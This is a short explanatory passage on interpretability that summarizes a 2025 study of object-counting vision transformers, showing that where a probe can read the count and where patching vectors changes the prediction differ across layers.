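Information can also be readable where it no longer affects the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. Replacing the vectors at the objects' positions in the middle layers changed the predicted count, although a trained probe could read the count there only weakly. In the final layers, the probe read the count from the same positions with more than 90 percent accuracy, but replacing the vectors there no longer changed the prediction. By then, attention had moved the information to the classification token.
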